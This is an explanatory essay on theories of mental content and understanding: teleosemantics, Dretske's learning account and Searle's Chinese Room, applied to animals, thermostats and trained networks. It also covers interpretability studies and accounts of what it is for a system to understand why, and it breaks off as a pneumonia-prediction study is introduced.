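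### What this gives a nutrient detector

Whether a nutrient detector represents the nutrient or a proxy for it depends on which theory one accepts. On Millikan's approach, an animal's response to sweetness plausibly means something like "energy-rich food", so it is false when saccharin causes it. On Neander's, the response means that a substance of the kind that excites the taste receptors is present, and the response to saccharin is therefore true.

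Millikan's theory also implies that very simple organisms can represent what they need. Dretske discussed ocean bacteria that have to avoid oxygen and contain tiny magnets, which steer them down towards oxygen-free mud. A bar magnet held nearby can steer them upwards to their death. Millikan holds that the bacterium's magnet represents the direction of less oxygen, because the steering system needs it to point that way. On her view, a bacterium that has no brain and cannot sense oxygen still has a state about oxygen. By Neander's reasoning, that state would represent only the direction of the local magnetic field.

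Even a bacterium can meet Millikan's conditions, so meeting them cannot require much insight. Teleological theories are meant to explain what a state refers to, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they do not usually explain how anyone grasps or understands a meaning. In "frog food there", "food" is the theorist's word for whatever made snapping worthwhile. The frog need not understand what food does once swallowed, and nothing in the theory implies that it does.

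The way toads learn to ignore dummies fits this. Ewert reports that a toad shown the same wormlike object repeatedly eventually stops responding. A second object of the same size but with different markings may immediately bring back the full response. The toad has learned to disregard one pattern. It shows no sign of having concluded that such objects don't nourish it, and neither Millikan's theory nor Neander's attributes that thought to it.

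### Training in place of selection

A trained network has no evolutionary ancestors, and its designers do not assign meanings to its internal states one by one. But training adjusts the network's numerical weights, keeping some settings and changing others according to their results. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that this is a form of artificial selection, and that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in minimising the loss, the measure of error used in training.

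It is harder to say whether any such function concerns the world. In pre-training, the first and longest stage for most language models, the model predicts the next token in existing text. The loss measures only how well the model predicted the actual next token, not whether the text is true. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) therefore argues that it is hard to identify a function in pre-training that is directed at particular things in the world. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) consider several other possible sources of such a function, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this later stage, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the model using that network's scores.

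Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland has moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people have heard, and a language model still says "Warsaw" when asked for the capital. The output succeeds as a prediction of what people will write but fails as an answer to the question. Williams holds that whether it counts as a success or a failure depends on how the model was trained. Pre-training strengthens a tendency to produce probable text, whereas human feedback discourages false answers, partly because they are false.

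The frog's problem also arises with human feedback. Reviewers who had not heard about the move would also reward "Warsaw", because they can respond to a fact only through what they believe. They usually approve of true answers, much as the small, dark, moving things a frog sees are usually food. A follower of Millikan could say that truth made approval worth pursuing, and so belongs in the function. A follower of Neander could reply that the training signal was sensitive only to the reviewers' opinions. Human feedback connects a model's training history to facts about the world, but it doesn't settle whether the model represents those facts or what reviewers believe about them.

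### When a matching structure counts

Even if a model has the function of giving true answers, its internal states might not represent the things the answers are about. One proposal is that they represent those things as a map does, by having a matching structure. Place cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is in particular locations, and the cells for neighbouring places tend to be strongly connected, so the connections mirror the layout of those places. Several models of route-planning suggest that rats use this map to find short cuts.

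Language models contain structures of this sort. Williams describes a study by Abdou and colleagues (2021), which found that words for similar colours produce similar patterns of activity, so the patterns are arranged modestly like the colours. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in models' internal activity along which events line up by date.

But matching structures are easy to find. Neurons differ slightly in hue, and someone ingenious enough could pair them with objects in a room so that the differences in hue matched some relation between the objects. Nobody would conclude that the hues represent the room. The problem also arises in research on large models. Landau and Keren cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that chance correlations multiply as models grow. When Gröger's team corrected for this, many reported similarities between the internal structures of different large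 models disappeared.

Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence, which involves two conditions. The first is causal sensitivity, meaning that later processing has to depend on the internal relations. The hues fail this condition because no process in the brain responds to them. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found better evidence of causal sensitivity in language models. When a model answered that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, certain layers added a particular vector to their activity. When they added that vector while the model was processing other countries, it tended to produce the capital, such as "Beijing" for "China". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so the mechanism is not simple, but the relation between country and capital does seem to have some influence on the output.

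The second condition is that the system succeeds because its structure matches that of the thing it is said to represent. The distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to match those between asteroids in another galaxy, but that match would not help the frog catch flies. An incidental match is more plausible for a model that handles only text. The way people use "turquoise" and "navy" reflects how the colours look, so a model could succeed by matching patterns of word use and resemble the colours only as a side effect.

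Williams suggests an experiment to test whether a model performs well because its internal geometry matches the world or because it matches word statistics. Australia's capital is Canberra, but "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney". Researchers could alter the geometry to match either the real capitals or the most common word pairs more closely, and see which change improved performance more. The closest existing experiment is by Chen and colleagues (2023), who pushed a model's activity away from the pattern associated with a city's true coordinates. The model became much worse at naming the city's country. Williams notes that they did not test word statistics as an alternative explanation. They also scored models that had only been pre-trained on whether their answers were true, while he thinks the proper standard was whether their text was probable. The result supports causal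 sensitivity but leaves the second condition open.

His question concerns models that take in and produce only text. When a model controls a robot, it is easier to say what its success depends on, because its tasks involve real objects. Either kind of model might meet both conditions for nitrate by using an internal scale of nitrate levels that helped it because the scale matched the levels in real tanks. The model would then represent nitrate, but whether it understood what nitrate does for a leaf would depend on what else it could do with that scale.

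### A duplicate with no past

All these theories make content depend on history, which leads to a strange result. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns it into an exact replica of him. The replica, known as Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But no process of selection or learning produced Swampman. If content depends on functions and functions depend on history, his brain states are about nothing. A toad created the same way would snap at worms, and its T5.2 cells would fire as an ordinary toad's do, but on this view they would represent neither food nor anything small and moving.

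Many people find this incredible, but Millikan accepts it in *On Swampkinds*. She argues that an organ that focuses light for no purpose is not an eye, and that activity in a brain with no purpose is not thinking, because nothing determines whether the brain is working correctly. Dretske defended a similar view with the example of a car that a storm accidentally assembles in a junkyard. The car's fuel needle never moves. It was never supposed to do anything, so it isn't broken, though we are tempted to say it is.

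The reply is less convincing when we consider consciousness. If the replica has the same experiences as Davidson, it can seem to him that he is seeing something red, and that already looks like a state about something. Some defenders of teleosemantics answer that without content he would not be conscious either, but to accept this, a doubter would have to deny that the replica has consciousness as well as content.

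Nicholas Shea takes a milder position, which Landau and Keren recommend for artificial systems. He agrees that the replica's states have no settled contents at first, but holds that they acquire them as the replica interacts with his surroundings and learns from feedback. A network whose weights had come together by chance would likewise lack settled contents until it had a history of success and failure. Ordinary copies of a trained model differ because their weights come from training. Buckner, in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, objects to relying on the past at all, arguing that backward-looking theories struggle to give states determinate contents while still allowing for error.

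At the moment it appears, a duplicate can do everything the original can. A history of selection may determine whether a state counts as mistaken, but it can't make the two differ in ability. Likewise, the tank controller couldn't check its reading against pale leaves, as the grower could, even if there were a stronger case that its number represents nitrate.

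## Whose reason explains the response

A system's history explains why it responds as it does, though it adds nothing to what the system can do now. The explanation often includes a good reason for the response, and that reason may be the system's, its designer's or nobody's.

### Reasons that nobody had

A common cuckoo lays her egg in another species' nest. Soon after the cuckoo chick hatches, it rolls the host's eggs out of the nest. There is a good reason to do this, because the foster parents can bring only limited food and their own chicks would compete for it. The cuckoo chick doesn't know this reason and has had no experience of competing for food.

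The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls such a reason a free-floating rationale. Cuckoo chicks that threw out the eggs got more food and left more descendants, so the benefit explains why cuckoos behave this way today, although no cuckoo ever had to think of it. Dennett sometimes writes that natural selection "recognised" the reason, but he insists that selection has no foresight and represents nothing. He calls the chick's condition competence without comprehension, meaning that the chick reliably does what is good for it without grasping why.

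Looking for such rationales can be useful in research. Many animals, from fish to people, have circuits that respond strongly to patterns with left-right symmetry. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that these circuits warn an animal that something is looking at it, perhaps a predator, a rival or a mate. Before there were buildings, almost nothing in an animal's surroundings had this symmetry except another animal facing it. A fish can benefit from the warning without having a concept of a predator.

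A blog post, *Dan Dennett, “Everybody talks that way”* (2015), objects that free-floating rationales are redundant, because once we have described a pattern of behaviour and how it evolved, adding a rationale makes nothing more predictable. Dennett argues that biologists who avoided such language would miss patterns they could use to work out what would have happened in other conditions. For example, if foster parents could feed any number of chicks, we would not expect egg-throwing to have spread. But a biologist could predict that by talking about food and offspring, without mentioning reasons. The objection therefore has some force against Dennett's wording, but it does not affect the underlying point that a benefit can explain a behaviour even when the animal is unaware of the benefit.

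### Comprehension by degrees

Dennett (1987), in *Eliminate the Middletoad!*, discussed Ewert's experiments on toads. Ewert's model contains only nerve cells, connected so that certain combinations of signals trigger a turn or a snap. It includes no observer inside the toad's brain who reads the signal for prey and decides to snap. Selection linked those signals to those movements long ago, as it shaped the wiring.

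Dennett thinks it is a mistake to conclude that toads understand nothing and that a truly intelligent animal must have an inner observer that toads lack. The observer would itself have to understand the signals, and we would still have to explain how it did. Human brains also contain nothing but wiring, though much more of it, and whatever intelligence an animal has is spread through the whole system. He denies toads a richer mental life because of their behavior, since they learn little and are easy to fool. If toads could discover that an experimenter was tricking them and take steps to prevent it, we would be more inclined to think that they understood something.

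On Dennett's view, comprehension is built up from competences. A cuckoo chick has a fixed routine, while a toad can at least get used to a particular dummy. Some animals can try out an action in their heads before they risk it, and people can state their reasons, question them and change their behaviour when the reasons no longer apply. The chick is very different from a murderer who knows what he is doing and why, but Dennett sees no point between them at which comprehension suddenly begins. Adding an alarm for a flat nitrate reading would move the tank controller slightly further along the same scale.

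Dennett also advises against attributing comprehension to an animal when we can explain its competence without it. This seems to conflict with his gradualism. If comprehension consists of competences, we could always explain a clever act by listing them, and would never have to attribute comprehension to anyone. The advice makes more sense as a comparison between simpler and richer sets of competences. A fixed routine is enough to explain the chick's behavior, but not that of a burglar who changes his plan when he finds a new lock on the door. One can still doubt that any number of competences adds up to grasping a reason. The philosophers Fred Dretske and John Searle both thought something else was needed, but they disagreed about what.

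### Dretske's argument from learning

Dretske wanted to explain how the meaning of an internal state could affect what an animal does. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, recounts Dretske's example of a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The word she sings means "love", but the same sound would have broken the glass whatever it meant. Brain states also have their effects through their physical properties, so it is unclear what is left for their meaning to explain.

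Dretske's answer depends on distinguishing two kinds of cause. When a boiler comes on, the triggering cause is that the air cooled and a metal strip in the thermostat bent, closing a circuit. The structuring cause, which explains why the strip's bending turns on the boiler at all, is that an engineer connected them because the strip's shape varies with temperature. What the strip indicates is part of this second explanation.

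The argument of his book *Explaining Behavior* runs roughly as follows.

1. Some internal states indicate conditions in the world, in Dretske's strict sense that leaves no room for false alarms.
2. What a state indicates helps to explain behaviour if it explains why that state came to control a movement.
3. In a thermostat, it explains this only through an engineer, who knew what the strip indicated and used it for a purpose.
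4. In an instinct, it explains this only through the animal's ancestors. Selection favoured the wiring because of what the state indicated in them, and the animal inherited it.
5. In an animal that learns, the state comes to control the movement because of what it indicated in that animal's own experience.
6. A state that gains control in this way acquires the function of indicating the condition, and so represents it.
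7. In an animal that learns, then, what a state means helps to explain the individual's own behaviour, and the animal acts for a reason of its own.

The philosopher Stephen Stich illustrates this with a rat in a box where pressing a bar produces food only when a light is on. A state of the rat's brain already indicates the light, but at first it has no connection with pressing. Through conditioning, the state comes to cause pressing because it indicates the light. It then represents the light, and Dretske would count it as a belief, or at least a primitive form of one.

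Robinson and Berridge's salt-deprived rats combine the two cases. Each rat had learned for itself which lever went with salt, so on Dretske's account that connection was the rat's own. A rat's appetite for salt also increases when its body runs short, and it inherited that response from its ancestors.

Jerry Fodor, whose disjunction problem Dretske was trying to solve, objected that the account needs a sharp line between the learning period and the time after it. While the rat is still learning, its brain state has not yet acquired a function and so cannot misrepresent anything. Afterwards it can, but there is no clear moment when learning ends. This is awkward for the account, though many real distinctions have blurred boundaries.

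Dennett's deeper objection is that if trial and error in one lifetime can give a state its meaning, trial and error over many generations should be able to do the same. Dretske accepted that his account leaves no room for innate beliefs. He could reply that evolution explains why there are cuckoos with this wiring, whereas conditioning explains why this particular rat presses the bar. That is a real difference in who did the learning, but it is less obvious that it determines whether a state has meaning. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though in ways that suggest a better theory.

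One can also ask how much the state's meaning contributes to the rat's behavior now. Suppose an experimenter stimulates the rat's brain after training so that the same state occurs in the dark. The rat will press the bar as before. What the state indicated in the past explains why the connection exists, but the connection no longer depends on it. Dretske can accept this, since he was explaining how the connection arose.

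### Whether training a network counts as learning

In his 1985 address "Machines and the Mental", Dretske denied that ordinary computers have access to what their symbols mean. He held that people do the adding and use the adding machine to do it. In a letter to Dennett, he allowed that an artefact could acquire meaningful states of its own if it learned, although it could not have them when first made.

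Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. A training program measures the network's error, calculates how a small change in each adjustable number would affect it, and shifts each number in the direction that reduces it. Suppose a hospital program has a single adjustable weight, w, and estimates the risk of death for patients with very low blood pressure as

risk = 1/(1 + e^(−w))

At first the weight w is 0, so the estimate is 0.5. For each of these patients in the records, training changes w in proportion to the outcome minus the estimate, where the outcome is 1 for a death and 0 for survival. If 80 out of 100 died, the average change is proportional to 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.3, so w rises. As w rises, the average change shrinks, reaching zero when the estimate is 0.8 and w is about 1.39. If only 50 had died, the average change would have been zero from the start, and w would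 have stayed at 0.

The program now gives a high estimate for low blood pressure because low blood pressure was correlated with death in its training records. No engineer had to know about this correlation. The case closely resembles that of the rat, whose brain state came to control pressing because pressing was rewarded when the light was on.

When an engineer chooses a blood-pressure reading as an input to a small network, the engineer knows what the reading means, and training only settles how much it counts. Larger networks develop internal states that no engineer specified. Grzankowski argues that machine learning could therefore, at least in principle, give a machine intentionality that does not come from its engineers. He says researchers must examine what happens inside the network, as well as its answers, to find out whether it has done so.

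He contrasts two cases. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, is given a sentence in which John and Mary go to the shops and John gives a bottle of milk to someone not yet named. It predicts "Mary" as the next word. Wang and colleagues traced this to a circuit that finds the names, suppresses any that occur twice and outputs the one left over. The answer is right, but nothing in that procedure concerns giving. An English speaker would have a better reason for saying "Mary", namely that people don't usually give things to themselves.

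The second case is a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Li and colleagues gave it only lists of moves, without a board or rules. They found internal states that corresponded to the contents of the squares. When they altered these states mid-calculation, the network predicted moves that suited the altered board, so the states were helping to produce the predictions. Grzankowski thinks that if the states came to do this because of what they represent, they meet Dretske's standard. He leaves open what exactly they represent, since the network never encountered a physical board.

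Training seems closer to learning than to inheritance in one respect, because it corrects the outputs of the same network whose weights it changes, whereas a cuckoo chick's wiring came from its ancestors' successes. This difference holds even though a separate program adjusts the network from outside and many networks stay fixed once people start using them. A sceptic could cite those two facts to argue that a network doesn't learn at all, and that a finished one is more like the chick, whose wiring was in place before it met an egg.

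A bigger difference between the rat and the hospital program is where the goal comes from. An experimenter decides that food will follow the light, but not that the rat will want food. An engineer decides what counts as an error for the hospital program. If someone swapped the labels for death and survival, training would produce the opposite estimates just as efficiently.

A clinician who already knew the death rate could have typed 1.39 into a hand-written program, and that monitor would give the same estimates as the trained one. On Dretske's account, the two would still differ in whose reason explains the number, because the clinician's judgement explains it in the programmed monitor and the network's training history explains it in the trained one. This difference matters in practice, since training can pick up a pattern that no clinician knew about. But a formula with one adjustable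 number comes so close to meeting the standard that it is hard to see this as the difference between having a mind and lacking one. Grzankowski is similarly cautious, speaking of a spark of intelligence without offering sufficient conditions for real intelligence.

### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that running a program could never be enough for understanding. His first target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program would correctly answer that he did not, although the story doesn't say so.

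Searle imagines himself locked in a room with several batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese and recognises the characters only by their shapes. The rules tell him which characters to pass out in response to those that come in. Unknown to him, the people outside regard the batches as background information, a story about a hamburger and questions, and his responses as answers. He eventually gets so good at following the rules that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't know what the story is about.

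The man in Searle's Chinese room does what a computer does when it runs the program. If running the program were enough for understanding Chinese, he would understand it, but he doesn't. Searle concludes that a computer doesn't understand Chinese either, at least not because of its program, since manipulating symbols by their shapes does not supply their meanings. The argument would apply equally to a trained network, because the man could do all its multiplications with pencil and paper, including those that adjust the weights.

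Searle scorned the computer scientist John McCarthy's remark that even thermostats can have beliefs. He wrote that the study of the mind begins with facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, and that any theory implying otherwise is false. He thought that if thermostats have beliefs, a theory of mind can no longer explain what distinguishes minds from livers and light switches. He admitted asserting this without argument. A gradualist such as Dennett could answer that placing a thermostat at the bottom of a scale still distinguishes it from a person, but Searle held that a computer has no understanding at all, rather than a small amount.

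Searle says we describe an automatic door as "knowing" when to open because tools are extensions of our purposes. This leads to a distinction between three kinds of intentionality. A gardener's thought that her plants need water has intrinsic intentionality, because it is about water whether or not anyone interprets it. The word "water" in a note she leaves for a neighbour has only derived intentionality, like the tank controller's "160". If she says the soil "wants" water, she attributes only as-if intentionality, since the soil wants nothing. On his view, saying that the controller "thinks" there is plenty of nitrate likewise attributes a belief it does not have.

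### The systems reply and the robot reply

The most common reply to the Chinese Room is that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the system made up of him, the rulebook and his notes does. Searle answers that if the man memorised the rules, did all the calculations in his head and worked outdoors, he would contain the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese.

McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied by imagining that Mr Hyde carries out in his head a process called Dr Jekyll, which converses in Chinese. Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy held that Jekyll might, if certain other conditions were met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes how David Cole developed this idea. If someone outside the room asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?", the answer will not give Searle's height or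 draw on his memories. Cole argues that any understanding there is belongs to someone other than the man following the rules.

This exposes a gap in Searle's argument, because the man's ignorance does not prove that nothing else understands. But it gives no reason to believe in a second mind. Searle objects that the only evidence for one is the behaviour, and the dispute is about whether such behaviour is enough. He adds that his stomach also processes information, under some description, and nobody concludes that it understands anything.

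Supporters of the robot reply concede that a computer confined to a room would not understand its symbols. They propose putting it inside a robot with a camera and movable arms, so that it could connect the word "hamburger" with hamburgers. Searle points out that they have already admitted that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this. He still understands no more than he did before, although he has more symbols to process.

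Fodor objected that although a little man shuffling paper may be the wrong connection between a robot's symbols and the world, it doesn't follow that every connection would be wrong. Dretske proposes one that might be right, which the system acquires through learning. What the man in the room knows about the symbols would then be irrelevant, just as it doesn't matter whether a single nerve cell in the rat knows about the light.

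Searle says that brains are machines, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could also think and understand. In his view, running a program doesn't provide those powers, and experiments would have to show which other materials might. The weakness of this position is that he never says precisely what the powers are, so nobody knows what to test for.

### Whether human purposes are derived too

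Dennett attacks the distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality, starting with a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. Someone ships it to Panama, whose quarter-balboa coins from 1966 to 1984 were made from the same stock as quarters and are indistinguishable from them to such machines. If the local owner chooses the machine because it accepts these coins, the internal state that used to mean "quarter" now means "quarter-balboa", though nothing inside the machine has changed. Almost everyone accepts this for drinks machines, because their states mean only what people use them to mean.

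He then asks us to imagine wanting to see the twenty-fifth century. You have yourself frozen in a capsule until 2401 and build a giant robot to carry and protect it. Since you will be unconscious, the robot has to find its own energy, foresee dangers and form alliances with other robots. It may develop projects you never intended, and another robot might persuade it to abandon you. If everything a designer builds for a purpose has only derived intentionality, this robot's plans are not about anything in their own right.

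According to Dennett, the same must then be true of us. We are what the biologist Richard Dawkins calls "survival machines" for our genes, and natural selection shaped us over millions of years just as you shaped the robot. Our intentionality would derive from natural selection, which itself represents nothing. More radically, Dennett concludes that there may sometimes be no deeper fact about what a person means, just as there may be no fact about what the drinks machine's state means during its first day in Panama.

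A supporter of Searle can reply that "derived" has changed its meaning, from depending on interpreters to originating in a process of design. The gardener's note is about water because people interpret it that way. Selection may have produced her brain, but her thoughts don't depend on anyone interpreting them. This reply seems right, but it also weakens the case against machines. If being produced for a purpose doesn't make the gardener's thoughts derivative, being built for one doesn't by itself make the robot's plans derivative. Searle would then need to rely on his separate claim that brains have causal powers that programs lack.

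### Three machines compared

The three philosophers would give different accounts of the tank controller, a risk alarm that a clinician wrote by hand, and a trained network.

| | Tank controller | Hand-written risk alarm | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Some competence and almost no comprehension | More competence if it combines several signs, but still very little comprehension | As much comprehension as its range of competences amounts to |
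| Dretske | The engineer's reason explains the response | The clinician's reason explains the response | The network may have a reason of its own, if training put its states in control because of what they indicated |
| Searle | No understanding, and only derived intentionality | The same | The same, however it acquired its program |

Even if Dretske's account gives the trained hospital program a reason of its own, that reason is only that high estimates were more often right when blood pressure was low. A doctor's reason includes what low pressure does to the brain and kidneys, which she can also apply to a patient unlike any in the records.

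## Knowing why a variable bears on the outcome

Because the doctor knows what low blood pressure does to the body, she can answer questions that the hospital program cannot, such as what would probably happen if a drug raised the pressure or if the patient went without fluids overnight.

Her extra knowledge answers the causal question about blood pressure. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think such knowledge is a structure inside the person or machine, and others think it is a set of abilities. The dispute matters in practice because a program can predict deaths accurately and still give advice that would cause more deaths.

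### A table and an equation

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, compare two imaginary programs that predict how far an object will fall in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores measured distances for a limited set of times and returns the entry that matches. EQUATION calculates the distance from Newton's laws:

d = ½ × g × t²

Here t is the time in seconds and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. For a fall of 2 seconds, EQUATION gives ½ × 9.8 × 4, or 19.6 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, which affects real measurements. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76 per cent.

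Two scientists could accept all these facts and still disagree about which program understands falling objects more deeply. Chen and colleagues' Dr Benchmark thinks scoring well is at least part of understanding, and so chooses LOOK-UP. Their Dr Decode treats a score as indirect evidence of understanding and chooses EQUATION, because its formula captures something about the process that produced the distances.

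Dr Decode holds a model-based account, on which understanding depends on what is inside a system. EQUATION represents how distance depends on time, but LOOK-UP doesn't. On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what a system can do, and most AI researchers test for it that way.

An ability-based account can still favour EQUATION, because LOOK-UP got its higher score on a test made up mostly of questions whose answers it had stored. Suppose LOOK-UP has entries for 1, 2 and 3 seconds and someone asks about 2.5. EQUATION gives about 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP returns nothing. An engineer could make LOOK-UP take the midpoint of its entries for 2 and 3 seconds, which would give 31.9 metres, a good estimate if air resistance were negligible. But if LOOK-UP extended the line through those two entries to 10 seconds, it would predict a fall of about 216 metres, when the true distance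 in a vacuum is 490 metres.

Both accounts have difficulties. The right internal structure is of little use if it doesn't influence behaviour. We would hesitate to say that someone understood gravitation if their brain encoded Newton's law but they constantly misapplied it. Such structures are also hard to detect from outside. Chen and colleagues mention a program that predicted taxi routes well, although tests of its predictions implied a street map with impossible streets.

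A finite set of correct answers is compatible with many different abilities, which is a problem for ability-based accounts. If EQUATION does well on objects falling in a vacuum, it might understand falling objects in general or only medium-sized ones in a vacuum. Scores are even less informative when developers have optimised a system for the test.

Some people would add a requirement about experience or history. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex through many conversations. It has never met a second Alex, who is so similar that talking to her instead would have left the program in exactly the same state. As with Davidson's replica in the swamp, this difference in history would not affect what the program can do, but Chen and colleagues suggest we may be tempted to say it understands only the first Alex.

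Chen and colleagues do not endorse any one account of understanding. They want researchers to say which account they are using, and whether they treat a test result as understanding itself or just as evidence of it. Doing so would prevent some pointless arguments, but for the causal question we can be more specific about which abilities count.

### Asking what would have been different

The philosopher James Woodward holds that to "see" or "grasp" how things are connected is to be able to answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?" Someone who understands falling objects can say that doubling the time of a fall would quadruple the distance, and that an object would fall more slowly on the Moon, where g is about 1.6 m/s². A fall of 2 seconds there would cover only 3.2 metres.

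EQUATION takes only a time as input, so it cannot be used to answer the question about the Moon unless someone changes g. That single change would correct all its predictions, because the formula separates the things that could vary independently. LOOK-UP only lists results, so someone correcting it would have to replace every entry and would need to know the right distances already.

Even so, it would be generous to say that EQUATION understands why objects fall. Nothing in it connects g with the mass of a planet, and it can't explain its answer to anyone. The philosopher Alison Hills gives a fuller list of abilities in *Understanding Why* (2015). Someone who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can infer the result from the reason and the reason from the result, and can do the same in similar cases.

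The lettuce grower has these abilities. She can follow an agronomist's account of how plants use nitrogen and explain it to her son. She expects pale leaves when nitrate is low, and suspects low nitrate when she sees pale leaves. If her spinach turned pale, she could adapt the explanation. Her son could memorise the sentence "lettuce needs nitrogen to make chlorophyll" and repeat it to a customer. He would then know why the leaves were pale, on his mother's authority, but he couldn't answer if the customer asked about spinach. Hills argues from cases like this that understanding why takes more than knowing a correct explanation.

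Hills' list is harder for a machine to satisfy than Woodward's question because it includes giving explanations. That requirement may also be too hard for some people. A mechanic can know exactly what would happen if she tightened a belt and still be unable to explain it to an apprentice. It seems better to treat explaining as one good sign of understanding than to always require it.

### Why people ask whether someone understands

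In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) begin by asking why people have a concept of understanding. We rely on pilots and doctors whose work we mostly cannot observe, and we want to know whether their competence is robust, meaning that it will survive unfamiliar conditions. Even a perfect record may not show this, because it may cover only routine cases. They propose that we use understanding as a proxy for robustness. It takes a few minutes to ask a doctor to explain a diagnosis or say what she would do if the drug didn't work, whereas it could take years to observe enough difficult cases.

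They give the example of a novice driver who knows to pull over when the temperature gauge enters the red. A mechanic knows that coolant circulates between the engine and the radiator, and that a faulty thermostat can block it. The mechanic can therefore predict which repair will work. The driver's rule is correct, but it doesn't help her with the repair.

On their account, the mechanic's understanding consists in a mental model of the engine, an internal representation that preserves how its parts depend on one another. A good model allows prediction, and whatever a person can predict she doesn't need to store separately. Queloz and Beckmann express this with a standard formula from information theory. Let L(D) be the length of the shortest description of some data when nobody uses a model. Let L(M) be the length of the model, and L(D|M) the length of whatever is still needed to recover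 the data once the model is known. The model compresses the data if

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

For a thousand measured falls, LOOK-UP needs a thousand entries. EQUATION needs one line, plus small corrections for air resistance.

Queloz and Beckmann reject the conclusion, drawn by some computer scientists, that understanding simply is compression. Johannes Kepler condensed two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets into three laws. A stenographer could also have greatly shortened Brahe's records by abbreviating the most common words, but the shorthand would have captured a pattern in the notation and been useless for predicting where Venus would be next month. Compression therefore reflects an understanding of the planets only if it comes from how the planets move.

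If understanding is a proxy for robust competence, a system could also show the usual signs of understanding without having what they are supposed to indicate. Queloz and Beckmann list signs such as concise explanations, success on hard cases and good answers to what-if questions. They say these signs work because it is difficult, at least for human beings, to show all of them consistently without a suitable mental model. The qualification matters because a person who explains an engine well has usually had to work out how engines behave, while a language model has been trained on an enormous number of explanations that people wrote. A fluent explanation is therefore weaker evidence of understanding from a language model than from a person.

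A system that cannot explain why a variable matters may still understand why. Human understanding has to fit into a human memory, and people need to demonstrate it and teach it to others. A network trained only for accuracy does not have to meet these conditions. Queloz and Beckmann expect such networks to develop what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complicated to communicate. Because a machine's explanations may overstate or understate what it understands, its behavior when conditions change is a better guide.

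### A network that stopped memorising

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, offers a deliberately less demanding account. A system understands some property of a thing if it meets four conditions:

1. It contains a model of the thing that is good enough for the purpose.
2. The model tracks the property without merely memorising examples.
3. Stable links connect the parts of the model to the thing itself, such as the fixed steps that turn a sensor's signal into the network's input.
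4. The system can use the model to make predictions, without an outside expert having to extract them.

Like Queloz and Beckmann, Freeborn wants a model that captures real structure, and he excludes a look-up table because it compresses nothing. But he doesn't require the system to explain anything. He thinks a physicist who catches a ball has some tacit understanding of how balls move, even though she isn't solving Newton's equations.

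One of his experiments shows a network changing from something like LOOK-UP into something like EQUATION. He trained a small transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 110 and 5, the sum is 115, so the answer is 2. He trained the network on 60 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got nearly all of those right but most of the others wrong. Its accuracy on the others improved little for a long time, then rose sharply until it was almost perfect.

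Freeborn then analysed the scores the network gave each possible answer. The scores followed a simple pattern that depended on the sum of the two numbers, as the rule for this kind of addition requires. A look-up table would not have produced this pattern. Tests on the training pairs alone would have shown nearly perfect results both before and after the change.

The change depended on the training method. Freeborn penalised large weights, which favours simpler solutions, and earlier researchers had found that without this penalty the network kept memorising. Most real tasks also lack such a neat rule. Freeborn therefore expects deep networks' understanding to be "fractured", a patchwork of regularities that each hold in some conditions. Some hold only in the training data. Training rewards any feature that helps predict the right answer, whether or not the feature is related to why that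 answer is right.

Freeborn proposes checking whether a system has merely memorised by changing things that should make no difference, such as the background of a photograph, and seeing whether its predictions stay the same. Answering Woodward's question requires changing something that should make a difference and seeing whether the predictions change correctly. Freeborn mentions a richer "causal understanding" that would meet this second standard, but he doesn't develop it.

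He explains the difference using notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(y | X = x) is the probability of an outcome y among cases where X is observed to have the value x. P(y | do(X = x)) is the probability of y if someone intervenes to set X to x. A storm is more likely when a barometer reads low, but pushing the needle down doesn't make a storm more likely. The two probabilities are the same in Freeborn's addition task, because the numbers being added determine the answer however they were chosen, but they can differ greatly in hospital records.

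### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients needed hospital care. Treating mild cases at home would save money and be more comfortable for most patients. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals. They trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the remaining 4,352. The models used up to 46 facts about each patient, including age, breathing rate and whether the patient had asthma, to predict who would die in hospital.

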